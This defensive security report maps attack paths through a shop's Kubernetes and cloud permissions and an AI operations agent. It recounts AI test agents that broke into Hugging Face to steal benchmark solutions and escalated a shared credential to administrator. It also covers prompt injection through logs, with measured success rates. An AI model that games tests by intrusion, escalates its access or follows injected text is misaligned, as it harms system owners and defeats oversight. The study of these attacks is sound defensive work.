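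A few choices in this drawing affect the results. The Kubernetes tool server also holds the repository token, but the agent has a separate arrow to the repository because the team can withdraw that token separately. The drawing assumes that an approver always merges. It has no arrow from cluster administration to customer data, although an administrator could probably read the bucket. It also assumes that the tool servers run outside the shop's namespace. If the cloud tool server ran inside it, the Kubernetes tool server could start a pod under the cloud tool server's account and reach the customer data too.

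### Blast radius as reachability

On a graph, the blast radius of a component is the set of points reachable from it by following arrows. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in agents, cites graph-based work that likewise defines the scope of an impact as every resource a subject can access in a graph of permissions. To calculate the blast radius, a program marks every point that an arrow from the component leads to, then every point that arrows from those points lead to, and continues until it finds nothing new. It examines each arrow at most once, so even a large graph takes little time.

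The cloud tool server reaches only the customer data. The agent reaches seven points, including both targets, and the public web pod reaches all ten other points. The web pod's ServiceAccount has no added permissions, so someone who reviewed only the RBAC rules would rate it as nearly harmless. Without the three arrows for data, the web pod's blast radius would shrink to the metadata service, the secret object and cluster administration, and the graph would no longer show any path through the agent.

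With the data arrows in place, four paths lead from the web pod to something the shop wants to protect:

1. Web pod, log store, agent, Kubernetes tool server, secret object, cluster administration.
2. Web pod, log store, agent, deployment repository, GitOps controller, cluster administration.
3. Web pod, metadata service, secret object, cluster administration.
4. Web pod, log store, agent, cloud tool server, customer data.

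If the shop removed its agent, only the metadata path would remain. That path is the shortest of the four and existed before the shop had an agent.

### Finding the fewest removals

A minimum cut is the smallest set of arrows whose removal leaves no path from the starting point to a target. Its size depends on which arrows the company can do without.

If the agent can stop reading logs, two removals protect both targets. Removing the arrow from the log store to the agent breaks every path through the agent, and revoking the administrator token breaks the metadata path. A single removal can't be enough, because the customer-data path and the metadata path share no arrow.

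An on-call agent that can't read logs isn't much use, though. If the web pod has to keep writing logs and the agent has to keep reading them, the shop needs three removals:

- Revoke the administrator token, which breaks the metadata path and the path through the Kubernetes tool server, since both go through the secret object.
- Stop the cloud tool server's role from reading the customer-data bucket.
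- Break the repository path somewhere between the agent and cluster administration.

Two removals are not enough, because the repository and customer-data paths share only arrows that have to stay, and the metadata path shares no arrow with either of them. A team would need four removals if it closed the metadata service and separately stopped the Kubernetes tool server from loading secrets, because it would be blocking two routes to the same token instead of revoking the token.

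The same reasoning works on any graph. According to Menger's theorem, the smallest number of arrows whose removal cuts off a target equals the largest number of paths to it that share no arrow. If there are several targets, the team can draw an arrow from each of them to one imaginary end point and treat that point as the target. If each arrow has a weight for how hard it is to remove, standard algorithms can also find the cut with the lowest total weight. An arrow that the business can't do without gets a prohibitively high weight.

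A team can sometimes remove an arrow and keep most of the feature. On the repository path, the shop could let the agent propose changes only in a folder that a separate GitOps account applies, and limit that account to the shop's namespace. The agent could still double a program's memory limit. This restriction works only if the shop has also revoked the administrator token, since an account that can edit programs in the namespace could otherwise load the secret.

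### Why no program can answer the general question

The graph shows what an attacker could reach with today's permissions, but some permissions allow a principal to change other permissions. A defender wants to know whether a principal could ever gain a certain right after any sequence of permitted changes. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that this question is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system.

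Their model keeps permissions in a table called an access matrix. It has a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, and can then add or delete rights or create or destroy subjects and objects. For example, one command might let a file's owner give another program the right to read it. A starting table is safe for a given right if no sequence of commands can put that right into a cell that lacked it.

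In their proof, Harrison and colleagues use permissions to simulate a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each cell of the tape is represented by a subject, and each subject owns the next, which keeps the cells in order. The rights that a subject holds over itself record the symbol in its cell and, if the machine is at that cell, the machine's state. Each command carries out one move of the machine and creates a new subject when the machine needs more tape. One particular right leaks if and only if the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can predict for every Turing machine whether that will happen, so no algorithm can decide safety for every permission system.

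This doesn't rule out an answer for an individual system or a restricted class of systems. If no command can create anything, for instance, the question becomes decidable, but Harrison and colleagues showed that it is still PSPACE-complete, which means that no fast general method is known. It is therefore little practical help that real computers are finite.

In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later corrected a proof in the 1976 paper that wrongly ignored deletions in systems whose commands each perform a single step. They replaced a faulty conversion between two versions of the safety question, and the paper's main theorem still holds. They also proved that it is undecidable whether a particular subject can gain a particular right over a particular object, which is the version of the question a defender would most naturally ask.

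### The take-grant model

According to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a more restricted system, also in 1976, in which an algorithm can decide the question in linear time. Doubling the size of the graph therefore roughly doubles the work. *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (Bishop and Snyder, 1979) sets out the system's four rules. A subject with the "take" right over another party can copy any right that party holds. A subject with the "grant" right over another party can give that party any right the subject holds. Subjects can also create new parties and give up rights.

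Rights can flow in both directions along these relationships. Suppose Alice can grant rights to Bob but can't take any from him. Alice creates an empty object and gives Bob the right to grant to it. Bob places one of his own rights there, and Alice takes it out. So the direction of a take or grant relationship doesn't matter among subjects that cooperate, and a group linked by such relationships can share everything its members hold. The algorithm only has to find these groups, check for certain patterns of links between them, and see whether a chain links somebody who wants a right with somebody who has it.

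The take-grant model is fast because its rules are crude. A take right lets its holder acquire any right the other party has, whereas Kubernetes and cloud permissions are far more selective. The thesis *Practical Take-Grant Systems* concludes that, with suitable extensions, the model can still find security flaws in existing systems.

Real clusters are closer to the general case. People can keep adding accounts and roles, and controllers can run any code, so no tool can guarantee that a principal will never gain a permission. A tool can give a cautious answer by assuming that every permitted change will happen and every condition will be met. If it still finds no path, none exists, provided the drawing includes every relevant arrow. If it finds one, somebody has to check whether the path is real. Harrison and colleagues compare this to a test for ambiguity in programming-language grammars,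 where a grammar that passes is unambiguous but one that fails may be unambiguous too.

They also recommend deleting trusted subjects from the table before asking about safety, because an owner can always give a right away, which would make the answer trivial. For the shop, that means leaving out the human cluster administrators. The GitOps controller has to stay in the graph, even though the shop trusts its code, because the shop needs to find out who else can direct it.

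Bishop and Snyder extended the model to cover transfers of information as well as authority. In their example, Baker has no right to read Charlie's file, but both can use a shared mailbox. Charlie copies the file into the mailbox, and Baker reads the copy. A test for rights alone misses this transfer because no permission has changed. Their extended test finds such transfers and still runs in linear time.

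The shop's log store works like that mailbox. The web pod writes to it and the agent reads from it, so information can pass from the pod to the agent even though neither has any right over the other. In 1979 the concern was that somebody might learn a secret, but when the reader is an agent, the writer may also gain the use of the agent's permissions. To cover this, a take-grant analysis would need an extra rule that treats a flow of information to an agent as a transfer of authority to the writer.

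### What the graph tools compute

Several tools draw such graphs automatically. Datadog's open-source *KubeHound* (2023) collects the objects recorded by a cluster's API server and adds an arrow wherever an attacker could move or gain privileges. It then searches for paths to critical assets. At its release, these included only Kubernetes roles powerful enough to take over the cluster, so the shop's customer-data bucket wouldn't count.

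On an example cluster with 827 pods, KubeHound counted 66,984 paths from containers to critical assets. Most were duplicates, because a single program often runs in many identical pods. Merging containers with the same name left 771 paths. Datadog analysed 18 paths that started at services reachable from outside the cluster. Sixteen depended on a permission to read secret objects, so fixing that permission would remove most of the paths open to an outsider but, by Datadog's counts, only about 13% of the critical paths in the whole cluster.

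These figures can help a team choose what to fix first. The number of paths is a poor measure of safety, though, because an attacker needs only one. If the shop stopped the Kubernetes tool server from loading secrets, the number of paths to cluster administration would fall from three to two, but an attacker in the web pod could still gain that access. The graph can be more useful during an incident. In another of Datadog's examples, a search starting from one compromised program narrowed the investigation from about 300 containers to 14.

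BloodHound, from the security company SpecterOps, covers identities across a whole company. SpecterOps' *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier* (2026) announced extensions for AWS and for Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's identity system for agents. The commercial edition can now draw an arrow from an agent to the identity it acts as, which covers the Copilot Studio case. Techzine's *BloodHound sniffs out attack paths in Okta, GitHub and Mac environments* (2026) reports that extensions also cover GitHub, so they could help with part of the shop's repository path.

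BloodHound also handles permissions that are dangerous only together. SpecterOps' *Traversable Edges* gives the example of two permissions on a Windows domain, neither of which is enough by itself for an attacker to take control. An ordinary path search follows one arrow at a time and would miss the combination, so BloodHound checks for the pair beforehand and adds a single arrow for it.

*Principal Mapper* (PMapper) draws the users and roles of an AWS account as a graph and simulates AWS's authorisation decisions on the analyst's own computer. When an analyst asks who can read a certain file, PMapper looks for principals that can read it directly and for those that can gain access to another principal that can. It could show that the cloud tool server's role can read the customer-data bucket. It probably wouldn't draw the arrow from the agent to that tool server, because that connection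 lies outside AWS's permission system.

### What the tools miss

For a company with agents, the most serious gap in attack-path tools is that they miss how data can influence an agent. KubeHound and PMapper work from permissions and configuration, so they don't show influence through a log line or a support ticket. Shamir's list of what BloodHound models for Microsoft's agents includes who can invoke an agent, who owns it, which identity it uses and which workflows it can start, but not the text it reads.

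A team can add the missing arrows by hand through OpenGraph, a BloodHound feature that accepts new kinds of points and arrows. But Robbins (2025), in *Attack Graph Model Design Requirements and Examples*, warns that users still have to design the model themselves. For the shop, somebody would have to decide which components act on what they read. SpecterOps is cautious about such additions. Shamir writes that BloodHound leaves out relationships it can't yet confirm reliably, because a graph is useful only if analysts can defend the meaning of each arrow. This keeps false paths out, but it also means a clean result doesn't rule out a path through an omitted relationship.

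Researchers have started to record how data influences agents as they run. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes a graph of users, agents, tools and document databases that adds a point for every tool call and an arrow for every transfer of information. The graph resets after each round, so hostile text that stayed in a database could return in the next round without its history. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) includes memory in its graph. In one of its test cases, a rogue agent sent an instruction with forged authority to another agent, which stored it as trusted memory and later used it to send an email without the user's confirmation. An auditor could use the graph to trace the email back to the rogue agent. These graphs record what agents did, so they can complement but not replace a map of what agents could do.

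Even a complete map may not show that permitted steps can combine into something nobody intended to permit. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls this semantic privilege escalation and notes that checks on individual tool calls can't detect it. The shop's agent is allowed to read stored files and propose configuration changes, but nobody meant to let it copy customer records into a proposal. The path to customer data in the shop's graph shows that an attacker could make the agent read the records, but to steal them, the attacker would also need a way to get them out.

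Conditional rules cause a different kind of error. A cloud permission may apply only to certain resources or under certain conditions, and an organisation-wide policy may override it. A tool that ignores a condition reports paths that don't exist, and one that assumes a condition always blocks an attacker misses real paths. Bishop Fox's *IAM Vulnerable*, which assesses tools for finding privilege escalation in AWS, describes identifying every path as difficult and in some edge cases impossible because of these rules. NCC Group's *Tool Release* reports that PMapper has added support for several of these policy types. WithSecure's *IceKube* describes a Kubernetes tool that stores attack arrows separately from ordinary relationships, so an analyst can delete a false path or add a missing one without losing the original data.

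All three tools also work from a snapshot. Datadog reports that KubeHound can collect the data for a cluster of 100,000 containers in under five minutes and build the graph in under half an hour. However, a pod that runs for ten minutes under a powerful account may appear and disappear between two collections. BloodHound records when it last detected each arrow, which shows how old the evidence is, but only repeated checks can find new paths.

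### Ranking paths without inventing probabilities

A real graph may contain hundreds of paths, so the team has to decide which to deal with first. Giving each arrow a probability and multiplying is an unreliable way to rank them, because errors in the guesses compound along the path. The path through the Kubernetes tool server has five arrows, and nobody at the shop could say whether 50% or 80% is closer to the chance of success for each. The whole path would have about a 3% chance of success with the first guess and about 33% with the second.

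Multiplying also assumes that the steps are independent. Three of the shop's four paths depend on the same injection, so if it works for one, it has probably worked for all three. Many arrows also have no meaningful probability, because the permission either exists or it doesn't. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) avoids the problem by assessing only whether a technique is feasible given the controls in place, and states that feasibility must not be read as a likelihood or forecast. It also assumes that an attacker with the necessary access can keep trying.

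Datadog suggests counting steps, since a longer path should be harder to follow. But the number of steps depends partly on how detailed the graph is, and an automated attacker may take several easy steps almost at once. Bishop and Snyder proposed counting how many parties have to cooperate, because larger conspiracies are harder to assemble, though they said the idea needed more study. Their measure adapts well to agents if the count includes everyone an attacker has to deceive.

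| Path from the web pod | Arrows | What the attacker needs at the start | What else has to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata service to cluster administration | 3 | Control of the web pod | Nothing |
| Cloud tool server to customer data | 4 | Text in a web address | The agent follows the text and has some way to send the records out |
| Kubernetes tool server to cluster administration | 5 | Text in a web address | The agent follows the text, and its own program fails to wait for approval or an approver agrees |
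| Repository to cluster administration | 5 | Text in a web address | The agent follows the text, and an approver merges the change |

The two longest paths have the same number of arrows, but the repository path is harder for an attacker because the repository itself requires a merge. On the path through the Kubernetes tool server, only the agent's own program enforces the wait. Comparing the metadata path with the customer-data path is difficult because it depends on how likely an attacker is to take over the web pod. The shop doesn't need to make that comparison, because revoking an unused token and narrowing one cloud role both take little work.

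A number is more useful when the team can measure it. The shop could get a number for the arrow from the log store to the agent by running the injection tests that Podala Narasimha proposes, and it could run a drill to see how often approvers notice a bad change.

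## Paths between services, from one pod to a whole cluster

The shop's shortest attack path runs from the public web pod through the instance metadata service and a secret object to cluster administration. Once an attacker controls the pod, every step uses access the shop's configuration allows. Such paths exist because several Kubernetes and cloud permissions allow much more than their names suggest.

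### Kubernetes permissions that widen access

An RBAC rule pairs a verb, such as "get" or "create", with a kind of object, such as pods. Rules for some kinds of object also give the holder the permissions of other principals. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* describes the main cases. The table adds common reasons for granting these rules and ways to remove unneeded access.

| Permission | Why a team might grant it | What else it gives | Setting that removes the excess |
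|---|---|---|---|
| Reading secrets ("get", "list" or "watch") | A program needs its own password | Every credential stored in the secrets that the rule covers | Allow "get" on individually named secrets only |
| Creating pods, or objects that create pods | The principal deploys software | The namespace's secrets and storage, and the permissions of every ServiceAccount there | Keep powerful ServiceAccounts and secrets in another namespace, and reject privileged pods |
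| Issuing ServiceAccount tokens | A program obtains tokens for pods that it manages | The permissions of every account that the rule covers | Limit the rule to named accounts |
| Impersonating users | Support staff need to act with another user's permissions | Everything those users may do | Limit the rule to named users without administrator rights |
| "bind" and "escalate" on roles | An installer creates roles for the software it installs | Permissions that the holder lacks, up to full administration | Withhold both, and have administrators apply role changes |
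| "get" on nodes/proxy | A monitoring tool reads figures and logs from the nodes | The ability to run commands in every pod on those nodes | Grant narrower permissions for the figures alone |

The API server responds to a "list" request with the full contents of each secret, although the verb suggests it returns only names. An agent that can list secrets but not "get" them can therefore still read their contents.

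For operations agents, the permission to create pods probably matters most, because deploying and repairing software depends on it. Whoever creates a pod chooses which of the namespace's secrets it loads and which ServiceAccount it uses. Kubernetes therefore advises teams to treat boundaries within a namespace as weak. If the cluster also accepts privileged pods, which run with almost the same powers as the node's administrator, the creator can take over the node. Permission to create PersistentVolumes, the objects that represent storage, can also allow a takeover, because the storage may be the node's own file system. An admission policy can reject dangerous pods by enforcing either of two standards that Kubernetes publishes, Baseline and Restricted.

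A principal that can issue tokens can act as another account without starting a pod. It asks the API server for a token for that account, and its later requests are logged under that account's name.

To prevent accidents, Kubernetes suggests that administrators work from an account with few permissions and impersonate a stronger one only when they need to. This arrangement is riskier for an agent, because injected text could lead it to impersonate the stronger account at any time.

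Kubernetes normally prevents a principal from creating a role with more permissions than it has itself. The "escalate" verb lifts this restriction for roles, and "bind" lifts it for role bindings. Without either verb, a principal that can edit bindings can still give its own permissions to a second account. An intruder could use that account after the team revokes the first.

Google Cloud's *Best practices for GKE RBAC* also warns that a principal that can both request and approve client certificates can create one in any name, including that of a Kubernetes system component. Some other permissions weaken the cluster's defences instead of granting access directly. Where namespace labels determine which rules apply to pods, a principal that can edit a namespace's label can switch it to looser rules. An agent might receive that permission for a routine task such as tidying up labels.

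An agent's access can also grow after a review, without any change to its role. A rule that covers all kinds of object includes kinds that don't exist yet, so installing an add-on may widen what the agent can reach. Bindings can also outlast the accounts they name. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a new user with a deleted user's name inherits the old user's permissions, so a company that retires an agent should delete its bindings along with its account.

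The "system:masters" group needs separate treatment because its members bypass RBAC entirely, so deleting every role binding in the cluster would not reduce their access. Their requests also skip any outside authorisation service the cluster uses.

### Why "read-only" is not a safe category

Each node runs a program called the kubelet, which starts containers and reports their state. Monitoring tools contact it for memory figures and logs. Many of these tools hold "get" on nodes/proxy, a permission that covers most of the kubelet's interface, including the part that runs commands inside pods.

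In January 2026 Graham Helton showed that "get" is enough to run those commands. The kubelet chooses which verb to check based on how a connection opens, and connections that carry interactive commands open the same way as a read. The API server makes a second check on requests that pass through it, but a program that contacts the kubelet directly avoids that check. Helton confirmed the behaviour in Kubernetes versions 1.34 and 1.35 and found 69 Helm charts, which are installation packages for Kubernetes software, that mention the permission. Some of them use it only if the customer turns on a particular feature.

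Direct requests to the kubelet also bypass admission control. The API server's audit log records the kubelet's check of the account's permission but not the command, so an investigator could see that something contacted the kubelet without learning what it did.

Helton reported this as a vulnerability, and the Kubernetes maintainers closed the report because the software works as they intended. On 28 January they strengthened the warning in their documentation to state explicitly that the permission is not read-only. Patel (2026) points out in *Kubernetes nodes/proxy GET → RCE* that a company therefore can't wait for an ordinary patch. The long-term remedy is fine-grained kubelet authorisation, which replaces the single broad permission with separate ones for separate functions. In the meantime, a team can ask each vendor whether its tool works with the kubelet's narrower permissions for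 metrics and statistics. Network rules that keep other pods away from the kubelets also help, because they make a stolen token useless from most places, but they don't help if an attacker takes over the monitoring tool itself.

Suppose the shop's engineers want the agent to compare memory use across nodes, and somebody adds "get" on nodes/proxy to the Kubernetes tool server's role. In the attack graph, this would add arrows from the tool server to every pod in the cluster, including the GitOps controller and the cloud tool server, though a reviewer would see one more read permission in a role that already reads pods and logs. The agent could then reach cluster administration without an approver merging anything, even if the team had already revoked the leftover administrator token.

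Ordinary reads of secrets and pod definitions can also reveal credentials, and Helton recommends searching container logs for keys too. An agent's reader role should name each kind of object it covers and leave out secrets and nodes/proxy. The team should then check real examples of what the role returns, since the role's rules don't show whether a log contains a password.

### Crossings between the cluster and the cloud

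A cluster and its cloud account have separate permission systems, and companies connect them so that programs can work in both. Each connection has a good reason to exist, so teams tend to leave it in place.

The instance metadata service lets software on a node use the cloud without a stored key, but pods can also obtain the node's cloud role through it if nobody has restricted access. An administrator can prevent this by blocking pods' access to the service and using workload identity federation for the pods that need cloud access. The node's role should also be narrow, because an attacker who takes over the node can still use it.

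Federation bindings let companies avoid storing permanent cloud keys in pods, but they also mean that permission to create pods or issue tokens can give access to the linked cloud role. A binding should therefore name a single ServiceAccount in a single namespace, and only the platform team should be able to create pods or issue tokens there. Some clusters also accept cloud identities, so someone who steals a cloud role can use it to sign in to the cluster. The inventory should record both cluster-to-cloud and cloud-to-cluster access.

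Access brokers give engineers and programs one entrance to many clusters, so the company doesn't have to manage separate logins and can log access in one place. If the broker uses the same credential for every cluster, though, a thief who copies it can enter them all, and the clusters' own logs won't show whether the broker or the thief connected. If the broker has a different credential for each cluster, each with a limited role, a stolen credential opens only one cluster. A tool server that connects one agent to twenty clusters is also a broker, and the same rule should apply to it.

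A signing key lets one service issue identity tokens that other services can check without contacting it. Anyone who copies the key can issue valid tokens in any name those services accept, so revoking individual tokens doesn't stop them. A company can keep the key in a dedicated signing service, which signs tokens on request and never releases the key. An intruder who takes over a program allowed to use the signing service could still request signatures, but only until the team cuts off that program's access. The signing service would also have a record of each request.

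### Credentials leaving an inference pod in 86 seconds

*Breached in 86 seconds* (Sharma and Sedai, 2026) uses records from Microsoft's managed Kubernetes service to reconstruct a credential theft from an inference pod, which runs an AI model and answers requests to it. A malicious software package arrived in the pod, and 86 seconds later the pod's identity credentials had left the cluster. The attacker didn't need to exploit a catalogued software vulnerability or break out of the container.

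The 86 seconds start when the package arrives, so they exclude the attacker's preparation. Sharma and Sedai write that breaches still normally take hours or days, and a single reconstruction can't show how typical the faster time is. But an attack this fast defeats any defence that depends on a person reading an alert before the credentials are stolen.

Detecting the theft is also difficult. Inference pods often install packages while running, and many have a legitimate reason to call the metadata service. Sharma and Sedai found that an attacker's calls use the same address and headers as a legitimate program's. Limiting what the credentials allow before anyone steals them is therefore more dependable than detection.

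An inference pod can hold a ServiceAccount token, credentials for build systems and model repositories, and a cloud identity, so an attacker who compromises the pod can reach the cluster, the software supply chain and the cloud account. A tool server that handles every kind of call for an agent would hold a similar set of credentials. The shop runs separate tool servers for Kubernetes and the cloud, which limits this exposure, although the Kubernetes server also holds the repository token.

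Microsoft also found that 51% of the workload identities it observed in production were completely inactive. Deleting such an identity is one of the easiest ways to remove an attack path, provided the team first checks that no monthly or yearly job uses it.

### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents in an internal test of their hacking abilities, with some safeguards switched off. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the agents were trying to cheat on the test. They had inferred that the company might store the test's solutions and went to steal them.

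The Hugging Face case can show which permissions connect a single pod to many clusters and how quickly a determined agent can find those connections. It isn't evidence of how often a company's own operations agent would misuse its access, because these agents were intruders with no assigned work in Hugging Face's clusters. An earlier event inside OpenAI is closer to an operations agent's situation, since agents in the same series of tests had widened a shared credential issued to them into administrator access.

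Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an autonomous agent system whose model was still unknown. Four days later, OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely intruders. On 27 July, Hugging Face published a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), based on about 17,600 recovered actions. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* both retell that timeline. Delinea sells credential management software, so it has an interest in presenting the intrusion as a credential problem, but noze reaches much the same conclusion.

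#### From a dataset to a node

The agents started with no access to Hugging Face's internal systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset on 10 July and confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform. Write access was enough to reach production, because Hugging Face's software automatically processes uploaded datasets in Kubernetes pods.

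A flaw in this processing let the agents read files from a worker pod, including its environment variables, which contained cloud keys and a fixed password for an internal database. A second flaw let the agents run code in the pod, which gave them the pod's ServiceAccount token.

Hugging Face filtered the web addresses that its dataset software could fetch, and this had blocked earlier attempts to reach the instance metadata service. The filter didn't apply to code running inside the pod, so the agents could now contact the metadata service directly, and they obtained the node's temporary cloud credentials.

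The cluster accepted these credentials as proof that the agents were the node. OpenAI reports that the cluster denied one agent's attempt to read secrets with a node's identity. But that identity could be used to issue 24-hour tokens for the storage driver, which attaches disks to pods. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* explains that the driver's role let it create pods anywhere in the cluster.

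Hugging Face had no admission policy to reject privileged pods or pods that mount the node's file system. At 19:53 UTC on 11 July, the agents created a privileged pod that mounted its node's file system, which gave them full control of the node. They then spread to eleven nodes with pods that replaced themselves, so deleting the pods would not have been enough to remove the agents. Six minutes after taking control of the first node, the agents signed in to the internal database with the fixed password. Hugging Face's logs showed that the agents read from the database but changed nothing.

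OpenAI gives a somewhat different account of the node takeover, in which an agent used issued tokens and access to the kubelet to enter a privileged workload. If that workload was already running, a rule against new privileged pods would not have blocked this route, and Hugging Face would also have needed to restrict access to the kubelet.

#### From one secret object to many clusters

Between 20:23 and 21:32 the agents read the cluster's secret objects. One object held 136 keys, and Hugging Face traces everything that followed to that read. RBAC can restrict access to a secret object but not to individual keys inside it, so any program that needed one of the keys from the API server had to receive all 136. Splitting the keys into a separate object for each program would have made each read far less valuable.

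One key let new devices join Hugging Face's private network, including machines the company didn't own. The key carried a tag meant for automated build machines, which gave access to the internal build network. Delinea says the agents used the key to enroll 181 devices, while noze interprets 181 as the number of enrolled devices the agents could reach.

Another key belonged to the access broker. Hugging Face had given the broker this one key for many clusters and had mistakenly placed it in the system:masters group. At 22:43 the agents used it to gain administrator access to two clusters within one second. Role bindings could not have limited the agents, because members of that group bypass RBAC.

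The secrets also included a key for signing identity tokens, which the agents used to issue valid tokens. According to Delinea, Hugging Face saw the agents use these tokens only to read their own private datasets. But OpenAI reports that an agent used a forged token to download a private 731-megabyte file of test material from a user's account.

The agents also gained write access to source code. They changed a private repository, opened a draft request to merge the change and triggered the repository's automated build. Nobody merged the change, and Hugging Face verified that its published packages and container images were clean.

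#### How far the agents got

Hugging Face and OpenAI describe the cluster access differently. In Delinea's summary of Hugging Face's timeline, the agents became administrators of two clusters almost at once, then reached most of the clusters that accepted the broker's credential. OpenAI's summary mentions administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster and a privileged pod in another. Its detailed account adds that the agents used the broker's credential to list about 54 clusters and obtained a read-only inventory with administrator-equivalent access.

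The companies' counts may differ because Hugging Face seems to count the clusters where the stolen credential worked, and OpenAI the clusters where it could confirm what its agents did. OpenAI also reports that the agents gained administrative and host-level access across multiple clusters in under 13 hours, which is closer to Hugging Face's version. The wider count is more useful for a threat model because it reflects what the credential allowed, and another intruder might have used all of that access.

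Some of Hugging Face's restrictions worked even though its alerts were slow to reach the on-call team. The node's cloud role blocked every request to change cloud resources, although the agents had sent these as trial requests that wouldn't have changed anything. Permissions protecting the company's credential store and cluster keys blocked 84 operations, and network restrictions kept the agents away from the main production database. The only customer content Hugging Face found the agents had accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the tests.

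Delinea divides the intrusion into twelve steps and labels four of them as reads: those of the environment variables, the ServiceAccount token, the node's cloud credentials and the secret objects. It also describes ten of the twelve steps as reads, but that is too broad, since the ten include running code and enrolling devices. The four labelled reads supplied nearly all the credentials the agents used inside Hugging Face, so a review that looked only for permissions to change things would have missed most of the path.

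### The repairs and their order

Hugging Face fixed the flaws in its dataset processing and then changed the permissions that had let the agents go further.

| What existed | What Hugging Face did |
|---|---|
| Pods could reach the instance metadata service | Blocked access for all pods |
| Pods held fixed credentials | Moved more programs to workload identity |
| Clusters accepted privileged pods | Introduced stricter admission controls |
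| One broker credential opened many clusters | Shut down the broker and began rebuilding it |
| Intruders could use the token-signing key | Replaced the key |
| Credentials worked from unfamiliar networks | Began to restrict where they work and to flag unexpected use |

Delinea considers the block on the metadata service the most valuable of these changes. It would have kept the agents from getting the node's cloud credentials, which they used to obtain the storage driver's tokens. But OpenAI writes that an agent read the broker's credential with a compromised worker's ServiceAccount token. If that token could read the secret without the node's credentials, the block alone would not have protected the broker. A narrower role for the storage driver would have helped in Delinea's version of events, and separate broker credentials would have helped in both versions.

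Hugging Face also replaced every token and credential used by its infrastructure, including those on clusters that the agents never accessed, and rebuilt a core cluster from scratch. Delinea argues that this was the most burdensome part of the incident. When many programs share permanent credentials, a company can't easily prove which credentials an intruder copied or used, so it has to replace them all. Short-lived, separate credentials would reduce that work even if they didn't prevent the intrusion.

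An intruder would have a shorter path at the shop than at Hugging Face. The node's cloud role can already read the secret object that contains the administrator token, so the intruder wouldn't need a storage driver or a privileged pod. The team should still revoke the token first. It should then check which programs rely on the metadata service, block pods' access to it, and remove the node role's permission to read secrets.

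The public web pod never calls the API server, so the team can also use one setting to stop Kubernetes from placing a ServiceAccount token in it. The pod's account has no added permissions today, but the setting would help later if somebody gave that account a role or granted a permission to every authenticated principal in the cluster.

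## Paths through tools and the data an agent reads

Even without its ServiceAccount token, the public web pod can still influence the agent, because the agent reads the pod's logs. The pod logs whatever web address a visitor types, so an outsider can get text to the agent without taking over the pod.

### How outside text reaches an agent

Operational data mixes facts recorded by the company's software with text that somebody else chose. In a web server's log line, the server supplies the time and error code, while the visitor supplies the requested address and browser name. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) describes the same mixture in cloud logs, where anyone who requests a stored file chooses the file name that appears in the record. Programs that read a provider's logs therefore also read outsiders' text, even when the logs are accurate. Decoys add to the problem because an intruder who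 can write to one can expect a defender to read the result.

An agent may read several kinds of data that other people can write to:

- **Log lines.** Anyone who can cause an error or make a request that the system records can write to them, often without an account.
- **Annotations.** These are free-form notes on Kubernetes objects. Adding one takes permission to edit the object, but a developer or an automated build job in another team may have it.
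- **Tickets.** If customers' complaints go into the agent's queue, customers write part of its input.
- **Alerts.** An alert often fires when errors pass a threshold. An outsider who causes enough errors can start an investigation while the logs contain the outsider's text.

The shop could reduce the last risk by letting alerts start only investigations that can't change anything.

### Tests on operations agents

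In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues measured how often an outsider with no account and no inside knowledge could mislead an operations agent. They tested three sample applications (a social network, a shop and a hotel booking site) with two agent designs, two models and three harmful goals. The goals were to add an untrusted source of software, to downgrade a service to a vulnerable version and to weaken a security setting. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times. On average, the agent adopted the attacker's remedy in 90% of trials.

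The injected text gave a plausible but false cause for a fault, and a fix. The agent's job was to find a cause and a fix, so the text gave it an easy way to finish. The researchers also tried ten well-known injection phrases, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions, in the setting that had been easiest to attack. None worked, and the agent recognised the text as hostile in more than half of the runs. A model can therefore pass a test of stock phrases and still accept a false diagnosis.

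A trial counted as a success if the agent's answer matched the attacker's remedy, whether or not anybody applied it, so a human reviewer might have stopped some of these attacks. The models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, date from 2024 and 2025, and companies now use much stronger ones. GPT-4.1 was more resistant, but even with the more careful agent design, its answer matched the attacker's remedy in 82% of trials. The hotel site was the hardest application to attack because it recorded outsiders' text only in web addresses, where encoding garbled it. The shop's logs also record web addresses, but the encoding is weak protection, since the attack on the hotel site still succeeded in 82% of trials.

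*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models in April 2026. The models read logs, error reports and build output containing 32 different injected instructions, and their tools accepted any cloud or shell command. The test program intercepted the commands instead of running them. The table shows how often a model's first dangerous command exactly copied the injected one. Each figure is based on 160 trials.

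| Model | Told it could investigate and fix problems | Told to report and not fix anything |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |

The other three models copied the command in 12% to 33% of trials when they could fix problems, and almost never when told only to report. Adding two sentences to the prompt therefore helped a great deal, but it didn't protect every model, whereas withholding the tools that make changes did.

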